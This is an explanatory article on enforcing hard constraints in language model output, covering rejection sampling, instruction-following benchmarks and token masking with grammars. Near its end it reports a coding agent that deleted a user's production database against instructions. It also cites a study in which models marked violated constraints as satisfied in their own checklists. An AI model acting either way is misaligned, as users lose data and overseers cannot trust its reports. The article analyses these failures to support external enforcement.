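# Methods for enforcing hard constraints on language model generation

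## How language models produce text and what a hard constraint asks of them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. People often need its output to obey a fixed rule. A database query has to name columns that exist, a reply meant for another program has to be valid JSON (a common format for structured data), and a word puzzle may forbid any word longer than five letters. Stating the rule in the request helps, but the model may still break it. Constrained generation is the study of how to make every output obey such a rule, ideally without otherwise changing what the model would have written.

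### Tokens and probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, rather than directly on letters or words. Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols and replaces it with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab". Replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc", and then replacing "dc" with "e" gives "ede". This shortens the string from eight symbols to three and expands the vocabulary from three entries to five. After enough rounds on ordinary English, most common words are single tokens and rarer words remain in pieces.

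Language models have large vocabularies. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 32,016 tokens for the older CodeLlama, 128,000 for DeepSeek-3.2 and 262,144 for Google's Gemma-3, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088. A method that tests every possible next token against a rule has to run one test per vocabulary entry for each token the model generates.

Rules about letters and words are also hard to apply to tokens, because the same string can be split into tokens in several ways. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that the model Gemma-2B can write "amazing" as one token or as two, "ama" and "zing". Blocking the single token would therefore not block the word. For the same reason, *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) warns against judging a string's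 probability by its standard tokenization alone.

Given a prefix, meaning the text so far, the model computes a next-token distribution: one probability for every token in the vocabulary, all summing to one. The generating program draws a token, appends it and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text. The probability of a whole text $x = x_1 x_2 \dots x_n$, whose last token is the end marker, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

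$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The user's prompt sits in front of $x_1$, and every factor depends on it. For any one text this product is easy to compute. The hard quantity is the total probability of all the ways a prefix could continue while still obeying some rule, since that is a sum over an astronomical number of texts. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, note that language models give no tractable access to such sums, and most of the difficulty in constrained generation comes from there. (Diffusion language models, which refine a whole block of text at once, do not generate left to right in this way. The usual constraint methods assume models that do.)

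### Asking, training and intervening

The easiest way to impose a rule is to state it in the prompt. This shifts the probabilities, often a lot, but does not set the probability of a violation to zero. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) observed in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* that even models with extensive further training are liable to violate instructions as simple as a list of vocabulary words to use.

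Training goes further by changing the model itself. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) rewarded models during training whenever a response satisfied the constraints in its instruction. They tested the models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The share of prompts on which TULU 3 SFT, an open model, followed every instruction rose from 68.4% to 84.5%, so it still broke at least one instruction in about one prompt in six. Kim and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can make a forbidden text rarer but can't rule it out, because the last step of the network turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Fine-tuning therefore can't guarantee that a constraint will hold, but this doesn't rule out high reliability, and a failure rate of one in a million would be fine for many uses.

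The remaining option is to intervene during generation by changing how the program draws tokens or which texts it keeps, without changing the model's weights. Developers were already doing this crudely by resending a request until the reply had the right format. In 2024 OpenAI built a stricter version into its service. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a newer model using it scored 100% on the company's tests of complex JSON formats, while an older GPT-4 model scored less than 40%. The newer model had also been trained on such formats, so the gap does not measure the effect of the intervention alone.

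### Hard constraints, soft constraints and checkers

A hard constraint is a rule that every output must satisfy. Mathematically, it is a function $b(x)$ that equals 1 for allowed texts and 0 for all others. A soft constraint only makes some outputs more likely. In work on instruction following, *IFDECORATOR* (2025) and Peng and colleagues use the terms differently. They call a requirement "hard" if code can verify it, such as exactly 100 words, and "soft" if it needs judgment, such as emotional tone. The two usages mostly cover the same rules, but they differ when someone sets a threshold on a graded quality. Kim and colleagues, for example, accepted a story only if a classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for positive feeling. This rule concerns emotional tone, but it is a hard constraint in the sense of $b(x)$ because a story that scores 0.97 fails.

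A checker is a program that computes $b(x)$ for a finished text. Some checkers also have a prefix form, which detects whether an unfinished text has already broken the rule. "No commas" is very easy to check, since one pass over the characters is enough and a prefix fails as soon as a comma appears. Valid JSON needs a parser, which can also reject many prefixes early, for instance when a closing bracket has no match. Checking that code runs correctly is harder, because the checker has to execute it and an unfinished program often cannot run. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, sort such checks by how much computation they need and how early they give information. Scanning partial code for errors takes little computation, while simulating a robot or a chemical system can take a lot.

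How early a prefix checker can help depends as much on the rule as on the program. If a text must contain the word "amazing", the checker can't find a violation until the text ends. With a rule that requires exactly 100 words, it can find one earlier only if the text exceeds 100 words.

There is no agreed test for a polite tone, so a second language model usually acts as judge. Peng and colleagues tested this approach on a benchmark of response pairs, where the task is to pick the response that better follows an instruction. When the worse response broke only a rule about length, format or keywords, checking by code picked correctly in 60.6% of cases and the judge model QwQ-32B in 31.5%. When the worse response failed only on style or content, code was correct in 13.2% of cases and the judge in 48.1%. A judge model therefore checks tone better than code does, but still poorly. A system that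 always enforced the judge's verdicts would produce texts that pass every check but quite often aren't polite. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the output of their own method will also miss the real requirement if the checker does.

### The target distribution

Validity alone is too easy to achieve. A program that prints the same correct sentence every time never breaks the rule, and it is useless. The further requirement is to keep the model's behaviour otherwise intact, and the standard way to state it is the target distribution, which is the model's own distribution restricted to valid texts and rescaled to sum to one:

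$$g(x) = \frac{p(x)\, b(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} p(x)\, b(x)$$

The number $Z$ is the acceptance rate, the probability that a text drawn freely from the model satisfies the constraint.

Dividing the probability of every valid text by the same $Z$ leaves the ratios between those probabilities unchanged. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences, one saying that people first cultivated potatoes in South America and the other saying Africa. If both satisfy the constraint and the model makes the first 100 times more likely than the second, the first is still exactly 100 times more likely under $g$. This matters even to someone who only wants a good answer, because the ratios carry much of what the model has learned about facts, grammar and relevance. A method that changes them can return a valid text that is worse than what the model could have produced.

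The target is also the closest valid distribution to the model, in a precise sense. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for two distributions $q$ and $p$ is the average, over texts drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of $q(x)/p(x)$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the target, every text that can occur has $b(x) = 1$, so $g(x)/p(x)$ is always $1/Z$ and

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}\left[\log \frac{g(x)}{p(x)}\right] = -\log Z$$

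For any other distribution $q$ that produces only valid texts, the same algebra gives $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, g) - \log Z$. KL divergences are never negative, so no such $q$ is closer to the model than $g$ is. The order of the arguments matters, because the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, g)$, is infinite whenever the model has any chance of breaking the rule.

All of this depends on the choice of $p$. Kim and colleagues used Gemma-2B without a prompt as $p$ and asked for 30-token texts containing "amazing". Prompting for the word made valid texts far more common, but those texts differed from the target distribution. The word was concentrated in the opening positions, and the samples were more alike, scoring 0.438 on a standard measure of word-pair overlap, against 0.315 for the target. Whether this counts as damage depends on the user. Someone who has already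 written the rule into the prompt would naturally take the prompted model as $p$ and want the target distribution built from it.

Kim and colleagues proved that, if P ≠ NP, there is no general way to take a model and a checker and train a second model that efficiently generates from $g$, token by token. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no quick method of solution. In the proof, a model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a checker accepts only correct solutions. A second model that generated from $g$ could start only with solvable puzzles, so anyone could quickly learn whether a puzzle has a solution by looking up whether that model gives it a probability above zero. This would contradict the assumption. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that a rule against commas is hard, and some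 rules are trivial to enforce. For example, a text can be made to begin with certain words by putting those words first and letting the model continue.

### Rejection sampling and its price

Rejection sampling is a simple way to draw exactly from the target. It generates a whole text, runs the checker, and keeps the text if it passes. Otherwise it discards the text and tries again. Each try produces a given valid text $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and succeeds with probability $Z$, so among accepted texts $x$ has probability $p(x)/Z = g(x)$. The checker only has to determine whether a finished text is valid.

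The expected number of drafts is $1/Z$. By the identity above, this equals $e^{\mathrm{KL}(g \| p)}$, so each additional nat of KL divergence between the target and the model multiplies the expected number of drafts by about 2.7. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, state the same exponential relation for choosing a single token.

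Suppose a model writes 100 words, and each word independently obeys the rule with probability 0.95. The whole text passes with probability $Z = 0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Getting one valid text therefore takes about 169 drafts on average, or nearly 17,000 words generated to keep 100, and the divergence is about 5.1 nats. There is a 37% chance that the first 169 drafts all fail, and a 95% chance of at least one valid text requires about 505. The average depends heavily on the per-word probability and the length. It falls below three drafts for 100 words at 0.99 per word, and rises to about 28,500 for 200 words at 0.95.

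A prefix checker reduces the number of words generated without affecting exactness, because the program can abandon each draft at its first bad word. In the 100-word example, the average draft then lasts about 20 words, which cuts the total to roughly 3,400 words.

Real violations are not independent. They probably cluster, since a text on a technical subject needs many long words, and clustering makes $Z$ larger than the simple product. Still, Parys and colleagues found that small errors compounded over the length of the output on a program-writing task, where Llama-3.1-8B consistently placed 2–8% of its probability on structurally invalid continuations.

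The number of drafts that rejection sampling needs varies widely with the task. With the same model, Parys and colleagues needed only 2.06 drafts per database query, but 793 drafts to collect 100 distinct valid molecules of a required chemical class. Kim and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of 0.005, or one draft in 200, when GPT-2 had to give a story with a sad opening a happy ending, and 0.0023, or one in 435, for "amazing" in Gemma-2B. These are small models, and a stronger one that follows a rule more often has a higher $Z$ and needs fewer drafts. But the number of drafts also grows with the length of the text and the strictness of the rule. On one test that asked for XML files (another structured format) with a prescribed declaration, plain rejection sampling did not reach 100 valid files within the 2,000 drafts that Parys and colleagues allowed.

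## How often models break instructions that can be checked

Counting how often models break instructions is only fair if nobody can dispute whether a response followed them. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built the IFEval benchmark from 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, including rules about keywords, length, letter case, punctuation and format. For example, one type forbids commas, one asks for an exact number of bullet points, and another requires the response to end with a given phrase.

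The benchmark has 541 prompts. The researchers started from ordinary requests such as "write an essay" and added one to three randomly chosen instructions to each. They then used a language model to remove nonsensical combinations and reword the rest, and edited the results by hand. The rewording makes a model less likely to score well only because it handles one particular phrasing well.

IFEval has two scoring modes. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks seven edited versions, made by removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line, deleting the last line, or combining these edits. The response passes if any version passes. Loose scoring therefore accepts an otherwise correct response that opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it also accepts some real violations, such as a text that meets its word limit only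 after the first line is deleted. Strict scoring is the relevant mode for hard constraints, because a program that expects JSON can't parse a response with a friendly opening line.

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions under strict scoring but satisfied every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.8% and 43.1% on the same two measures. Loose scoring, which ignores stray formatting and opening remarks, raised GPT-4's figure for whole prompts by 2.4 points, so those problems account for few of its failures.

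If a program samples one response per prompt, the expected score for whole prompts is the acceptance rate $Z$ averaged over the benchmark. This average doesn't show whether retrying would fix the failures. A score of 77% could come from a model with $Z = 0.77$ on every prompt, in which case a second or third try would usually succeed. It could also come from a model that always obeys on 77% of the prompts and never on the rest, in which case retrying would be useless. Real models presumably fall in between.

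### How much stronger models have fixed

Models now do much better on IFEval. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, ranked 64 models on it, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first with 95.0%. If the scoring is comparable, that is a failure rate of 5%, compared with 23% for GPT-4.

Some of this progress is specific to the 25 types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, noted that many leading models, some with only two billion parameters, already scored above 80% on IFEval. They wrote 58 new checkable constraints, such as keeping two declarative sentences for every question, and attached them to requests from real users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on the resulting 300-prompt benchmark, IFBench. TÜLU 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

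Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the IFEval types. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, since they also chose constraints they expected to be hard. Their training experiments are more convincing. They trained a TÜLU model with rewards for satisfying IFEval's constraints, but changed the numbers in them. For instance, the maximum number of sentences might be between 20 and 40 in training prompts, but between 1 and 20 in test prompts. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training covered the test's range. A model that had learned to count sentences should have had little trouble with the change.

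Training on a wider variety of rules helps models follow new ones, but it can make their answers worse overall. In the same study, reinforcement learning on many constraint types raised one TÜLU model's score from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench and from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues observed that the trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, such a model is more likely to follow the rule and give a poor recipe. A bad sampling method can cause the same problem, producing text that is valid but worse than it needed to be.

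IFBench scores have since risen a lot. In late November 2026, *IFBench Benchmark*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Grok 4.3 therefore fails at most a third as often as GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in 2025, but it still fails on about one sixth of the test.

The top IFBench score has barely moved recently, and general ability does not predict IFBench scores well. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, published Artificial Analysis's results for May, when Grok 4.20 already led with 82.9%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the top of Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability, yet the leading Claude models scored only 54.3% to 58.6% on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that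 most labs concentrate on coding and tool use in the later stages of training, which rarely improves a model's ability to follow arbitrary rules. His explanation is informed but untested, although it fits the large gains that Pyatkin and colleagues got from training on rules directly.

Stronger models have eliminated most failures on single, familiar rules, so a person who wants one short text without commas can usually just ask for it. The remaining failures matter most when another program uses the output before anyone reads it, or when the request is less tidy than a benchmark prompt.

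### New wordings, more rules and extra work

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, examined whether a model that obeys one prompt also obeys close variants of it. They built a benchmark, IFEval++, by generating "cousin prompts", which make similar requests with small differences in phrasing, context or task. Among the 20 proprietary and 26 open models they tested, performance fell by as much as 61.8% when prompts changed in these ways.

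That figure is the largest drop, and a typical model may do much better. Some loss is also unavoidable when a test requires success on every variant. A model that passes each of ten variants independently with probability 0.95 passes all ten only 60% of the time. Even so, success with one wording is weaker evidence than it seems, since users will phrase their requests differently.

Real prompts often contain many rules too. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on MOSAIC, a benchmark they built with 4,000 prompts for business texts such as marketing emails and internal memos. Each prompt contains between 1 and 20 constraints, drawn from 21 types. Code checked the rules about format, vocabulary and sentence structure, while the model GPT-4o-mini judged qualities such as tone.

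Compliance varied widely with the type of rule. All seven models answered in JSON at least 97% of the time when asked. But when the rule was to organise the body into lists marked with dashes, Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66%, and a small DeepSeek-R1 model 7%. Llama 3.3 70B used forbidden keywords in about 19% of the relevant responses, although a program can detect them with a simple search, while Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never used them. Purpura and colleagues gave partial scores and counted anything from half marks upwards as compliance, so these figures are somewhat lenient for hard constraints, which must be met in full.

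Average compliance dropped for nearly all the models when the prompt contained more than 15 constraints. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones. Purpura and colleagues suggest that the models' architectures might explain this difference, but they could not test the idea because some of the designs are secret.

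Some rules also made others harder to satisfy. Models that had to use given keywords were less likely to reach a required readability score, probably because the keywords were long or technical. A sampling method can help by searching for the rarer texts that satisfy both rules, but if the rules exclude each other, $Z$ is zero and no method can produce a valid text.

Long lists of rules are hard to follow even when the rules don't conflict. If the rules are independent, the chance of obeying all of them is the product of the chances of obeying each one. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found steeper declines than this predicts. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied a single formatting rule 99.0% of the time, which would give about 95% for five independent rules, but it satisfied all five in only 47.5% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% with one rule to 83.3% with five, and DeepSeek-V3.1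 from 93.3% to 61.7%. The exact numbers are unreliable because each combination of settings had only ten prompts, and DeepSeek did better with three rules than with two. But the overall decline is too large to be likely due to chance.

Mittal's main experiment tested how well models obey a rule while doing other work. Research on prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later, inspired the experiment. Mittal took 90 IFEval prompts, six for each of 15 types of rule, and added a second task to each. The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or an article to summarise. The experiment used the same three models and more than 8,000 prompts in total, and Mittal did all the checking with code.

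Without the extra task, the models obeyed the rule in 86% to 89% of cases. Compliance fell in all 18 combinations of model and added task, by between 1.1 and 20.7 percentage points. Only half of these drops were statistically significant at the 5% level, before correcting for the 18 comparisons. When the number of arithmetic problems increased from three to five, o4-mini's compliance rose from 71.1% to 82.4%, while DeepSeek's fell from 84.4% to 68.5%. An extra task often seems to make compliance worse, but the study does not establish that failures rise steadily with workload.

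Following a formatting rule may also make a model less accurate. When o4-mini had to follow one while solving three arithmetic problems, its accuracy was 27%, which Mittal compares with 93% without a rule. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 93% is an average over single questions, and three problems are harder than one. The rule probably caused some of the drop, but it is unclear how much.

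### Rules that must survive a conversation

In all these tests, the model gets its rules and writes one response. But people often revise a text over several turns, and the rules from the first message should still hold at the end. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether they do, using 38 research briefs from 24 scientific fields. Each brief set five to eight hard constraints on a research proposal. In the main condition, the user spent several turns asking for improvements, such as a more novel idea or a stronger design.

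After each of the first five turns, a separate request asked the model to restate the original constraints, and the answer stayed out of the main conversation. The models' average accuracy on these restatements was 97.3%. A judge model then scored how well the final proposal met the constraints, from 0 to 4. Kruthof calls a run "knows but violates" when the restatement was correct but the proposal scored below 4.

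These rates depend heavily on the judge, so Kruthof ran the analysis with two:

| Model | Rate with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

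The two judges disagree so much partly because 84.5% of the proposals scored either 3 (a fail) or 4 (a pass), so a slightly stricter judge changes the rate a lot. The high percentages in the table mostly reflect borderline cases. Under the Claude judge, 91.1% of the failing runs scored 3, meaning the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it.

Human ratings are a better guide to serious failures. Raters looked at 109 proposals and found an outright violation in 7.7% of those written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written after requests for improvement. They were also harsher than the Claude judge: of 486 individual constraints that both rated, people marked 61 as stretched or violated and the judge marked 26. Both judge models found that requests for improvement lowered compliance by a similar amount, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, though the level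 of compliance is not.

Instructions can also conflict because they come from different people. Many applications put the developer's rules in a system message before the user's message, and the developer expects those rules to take priority. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested six models on system and user messages with incompatible formatting rules. Placing a rule in the system message did not reliably give it priority, and the models favoured certain kinds of rule regardless of which message contained them. A checker outside the model avoids this problem because it applies the rules the developer chose, whatever the user types.

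### Why stating a rule is not enough

Random sampling can cause violations, since a model always leaves some probability on texts that break the rule, but models also break rules without it. Mittal ran DeepSeek and Llama with greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable next token, and both still failed about 11% of the original IFEval prompts with no extra task. Kruthof likewise found no benefit from lowering the temperature, which makes sampling favour likelier tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a "knows but violates" rate of 76.3% at temperature 1.0 and 82.9% at 0.7.

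Kruthof's results do not fit simple forgetting. The original brief remained in the model's input throughout, and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the available space. Flash-Lite's rate was already 42.1% after the first turn, and it rose to 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth. When the user had the model review the brief during the conversation, Qwen3-235B's rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama's hardly changed. Kruthof did not test much longer conversations, where real forgetting might add to the problem.

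Asking the model to check its own work does not solve the problem either. Kruthof's prompts asked for a list at the end confirming that the proposal met each constraint. Across five commercial models, the judge found 282 cases of a proposal departing from a constraint. The model's own list included the constraint in 229 of these cases, and the model marked it as satisfied in 223 and flagged it in none. Some of these cases may be errors by the judge, but the list cannot be used to find failures if the model never flags any.

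Mittal proposes that the task and the rule compete inside the model, so the rule has less influence on each token when the task is difficult. The main evidence is that compliance fell more for some types of rule than for others. With one arithmetic problem added, compliance with the rule about a final phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 points for the other two models, while compliance with rules against commas or particular words hardly fell. Under this explanation, a model can apply a ban on commas throughout its response, but it must apply a rule about the ending hundreds of tokens after reading it.

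This is plausible, but Mittal did not examine the models' internal activity, and each of these figures comes from only six prompts. Some of the apparent forgetting may also have a simpler explanation, which is confusion about what the rule covers. The prompt called for an essay that ends with a certain phrase and then added, "Additionally, please also complete the following". A model could reasonably end the essay with the phrase and then answer the second question, and the checker would count this as a failure because the phrase no longer came last.

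A similar doubt applies to Mittal's remedy. Putting the rule under a prominent heading and repeating at the end that the model should follow it raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. But the new prompts also left out the original writing task. With a trivia question added, the average response shrank from 558 tokens to 248. The models had less to write and only one task, so the reminder can't account for all of the improvement. When the prompt contained several rules, a reminder raised compliance by only 1.7 to 5.8 points on average, and in some settings compliance fell.

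Conflict between the rule and the rest of the request has better support as an explanation. It explains the poor tiramisu recipe and the clash between keywords and readability. It probably also explains part of Kruthof's result, since a request to add another component can push a proposal over its budget. A sensible assistant might ask whether the rule or the request matters more, but the models did this in only 2 of the 282 departures. Kruthof notes that the models behaved very differently on identical prompts, which suggests conflict is not the only cause.

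The evidence is most direct for the effect of training, because scores changed when Pyatkin and colleagues changed the training. This suggests that models will improve further as developers train them on more kinds of rules, but will remain weakest on unusual rules, which developers are least likely to have tested.

### Two failures in use

For a long time, ChatGPT tended to use em dashes even when users asked it not to. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would now comply if users put the request in their custom instructions, which apply to all of their conversations.

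A program could have checked this rule as easily as a ban on commas, and the generating program could have blocked every token that contains the character. Knowing when to do this is harder, because users state such wishes in ordinary language and in many different ways, and something has to turn each request into a check. Blocking the character also doesn't stop a model from writing the same kind of sentence with a pair of hyphens, which may annoy the user just as much.

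The other failure, which did more damage, happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write code. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his production database, which held the real data. He later recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

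Here, too, a program could have enforced the rule before the agent acted. Enforcing it in the database would have been much safer than checking the agent's text. If the agent's account has read-only permission, the database refuses every change, however the agent phrases the command. A checker that searches each command for words such as "delete" is less reliable, because the agent might instead run a script whose effect is hard to predict from its text. Approved changes are also easy to allow, since a separate program can grant write access once the user agrees.

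Permissions do not stop an agent from using a permitted command for a purpose that nobody approved. Detecting this would require judging what the user meant.

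## Token masking, which blocks every next token that breaks a rule

A program that can check a rule on unfinished text can also enforce it while the model is writing, usually by token masking. Before drawing each token, the program works out which tokens would break the rule and sets their probabilities to zero. Developers mostly use token masking for formats such as JSON. It is fast and rarely allows format errors, but it doesn't sample from the target distribution, and researchers disagree about whether it makes answers worse.

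### The algorithm

The program repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model computes its next-token distribution.
2. A checker, which keeps track of the prefix, lists the tokens that may come next. For a format, these are the tokens after which some valid text is still possible.
3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.
4. It draws a token from the result, appends it and updates the checker.

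The checker permits the end marker only when the text is complete.

Suppose a field must contain a number written in digits, and the model gives probability 0.5 to "forty", 0.3 to "40" and 0.2 to "4". Masking removes "forty" and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. In symbols, if $A_t$ is the set of permitted tokens after the prefix $x_{<t}$, the program draws from

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \in A_t]}{M_t}, \qquad M_t = \sum_{v \in A_t} p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

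The number $M_t$ is the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted tokens, which is 0.5 in this example.

Only the second step is difficult, because vocabularies are large and the list of permitted tokens can change after every token the model generates.

### Regular expressions and finite automata

Regular expressions, which are compact patterns for strings, can describe many simple formats. For example, `[0-9]+` matches one or more digits. Software can convert a regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton reads one character at a time, and each character either determines its next state or makes it reject the string. The current state contains all the information about the prefix that is needed to check the rest of the string.

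*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) gives an example with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the checker blocks only "A". If the model writes ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" may follow. If the model writes "1" instead, the checker again blocks only "A".

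Before generation begins, the Outlines library runs each token in the vocabulary through the automaton, character by character, from every possible starting state. If the automaton reads the whole token without rejecting it, Outlines adds the token to the list for that starting state. During generation, the program looks up the list for the current state, which on average takes the same time regardless of vocabulary size.

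An example from Willard and Louf also shows that output can have a valid format and still be wrong. They asked GPT-2 medium, a small and old model, when the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a mask, it wrote that he was born in about 1895 near Paris. With a pattern that allowed only a year starting with 19, it answered 1952, but the correct year is 1928.

### Grammars, and tokens that do not fit them

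A finite automaton can't check JSON in general, because JSON allows lists inside lists to any depth and a machine with a fixed number of states can't track an unlimited number of open brackets. Such formats need a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to one another and to themselves. For example, one rule might say that a list consists of an opening bracket, some values and a closing bracket, while another says that a value can be a list. A pushdown automaton can check text against such a grammar. It is a finite automaton with a stack, a memory that lets it add or remove items only at the top. It adds an item when a list opens and removes it when the list closes.

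Parsers normally divide a text into symbols such as names, numbers and brackets before they apply the grammar. The model's tokens often don't line up with these symbols. In another example by Willard and Louf, a model writes the Python function name `foo` and the bracket after it as two tokens, "f" and "oo(". The second token contains both the end of the name and the bracket. A checker therefore has to work out which symbols each token could complete when the prefix ends partway through a symbol.

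Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, compute a table in advance so that the parser never has to examine each token's characters during generation. The table lists the sequences of grammar symbols that each token could complete or begin. In their toy language, B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, C is an "a" followed by one or more c's, and the grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B. If the model starts with the token "aba", the "ab" completes a B and the last "a" begins a symbol that could turn out to be either B or C, so the table lists BB and BC. The grammar allows BC, so the parser permits the token. The table can be computed in advance because it depends only on the vocabulary and the definitions of the symbols.

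Token masking is difficult to implement correctly. Park and colleagues found that some existing tools blocked tokens they should have allowed, or never finished preprocessing simple grammars.

### Making the check fast

Outlines can prepare a list of valid tokens for every state of a finite automaton, but not for every possible stack, because a stack can grow without limit. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) observed in *XGrammar* that the top of the stack is usually enough to determine whether a token is valid. With a JSON grammar and the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens depended on what lay deeper in the stack. XGrammar stores in advance whether each of the others is valid. It also works out in advance what text can follow each grammar rule, which reduces the 1,134 to 120.

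This and some smaller improvements cut the time to compute a mask from 65.8 milliseconds per token to 0.018. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, masking raised the total time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PSC, a method that leaves no tokens to check individually during generation. It relies on a theorem that, for any token, a finite automaton can read the parser's stack like a string and recognise exactly those combinations of stack and partly read symbol after which the token is valid. PSC builds these automata for the whole vocabulary and merges them into one. During generation, it runs the merged automaton over the current stack once and uses the precomputed mask for the state it reaches.

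PSC took between 2.2 and 2.6 microseconds per token in every test, regardless of the grammar or vocabulary size. The fastest alternative, LLGuidance, took about 72 microseconds for JSON formats and between 826 and 1,803 for Java and the database query language SQL. But PSC requires preparation, which with Llama 3's vocabulary took 28 seconds for an average JSON format, and 78 minutes and 255 GiB of memory for SQL. PSC also handles only deterministic grammars, where the parser never has to follow two readings of a text at once. Most programming languages and JSON formats meet this condition.

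Many users won't notice the gain from PSC. If a model needs 6 milliseconds per token, a mask that takes 72 microseconds adds only about 1%. PSC helps more with complicated grammars, with very small models, and on servers that generate many texts at once, each with its own mask. In those settings, Li and colleagues measured much higher speeds with PSC than with LLGuidance, close to the speed of unmasked generation.

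Comparisons between these tools are less reliable than they look. Li and colleagues measured about 26 milliseconds per token for XGrammar on JSON formats, while Dong, Ruan and colleagues had reported less than 0.04 milliseconds. The later test used a newer version of XGrammar with a different parser, and the formats and hardware also differed, so it is hard to know which figure a user should expect. Preparation time matters more for agents, whose required format may change from one call to the next. *XGrammar-2* (2026) is a successor to XGrammar designed for agents.

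### JSON services and the formats they accept

Developers usually describe the format they need in JSON Schema, a language for stating which fields a JSON object has, what type each value is, how long a list may be and so on. OpenAI and Google first offered a "JSON mode", promising only that the output would be valid JSON. In 2024, OpenAI added Structured Outputs, a stricter mode that makes the output match the developer's schema.

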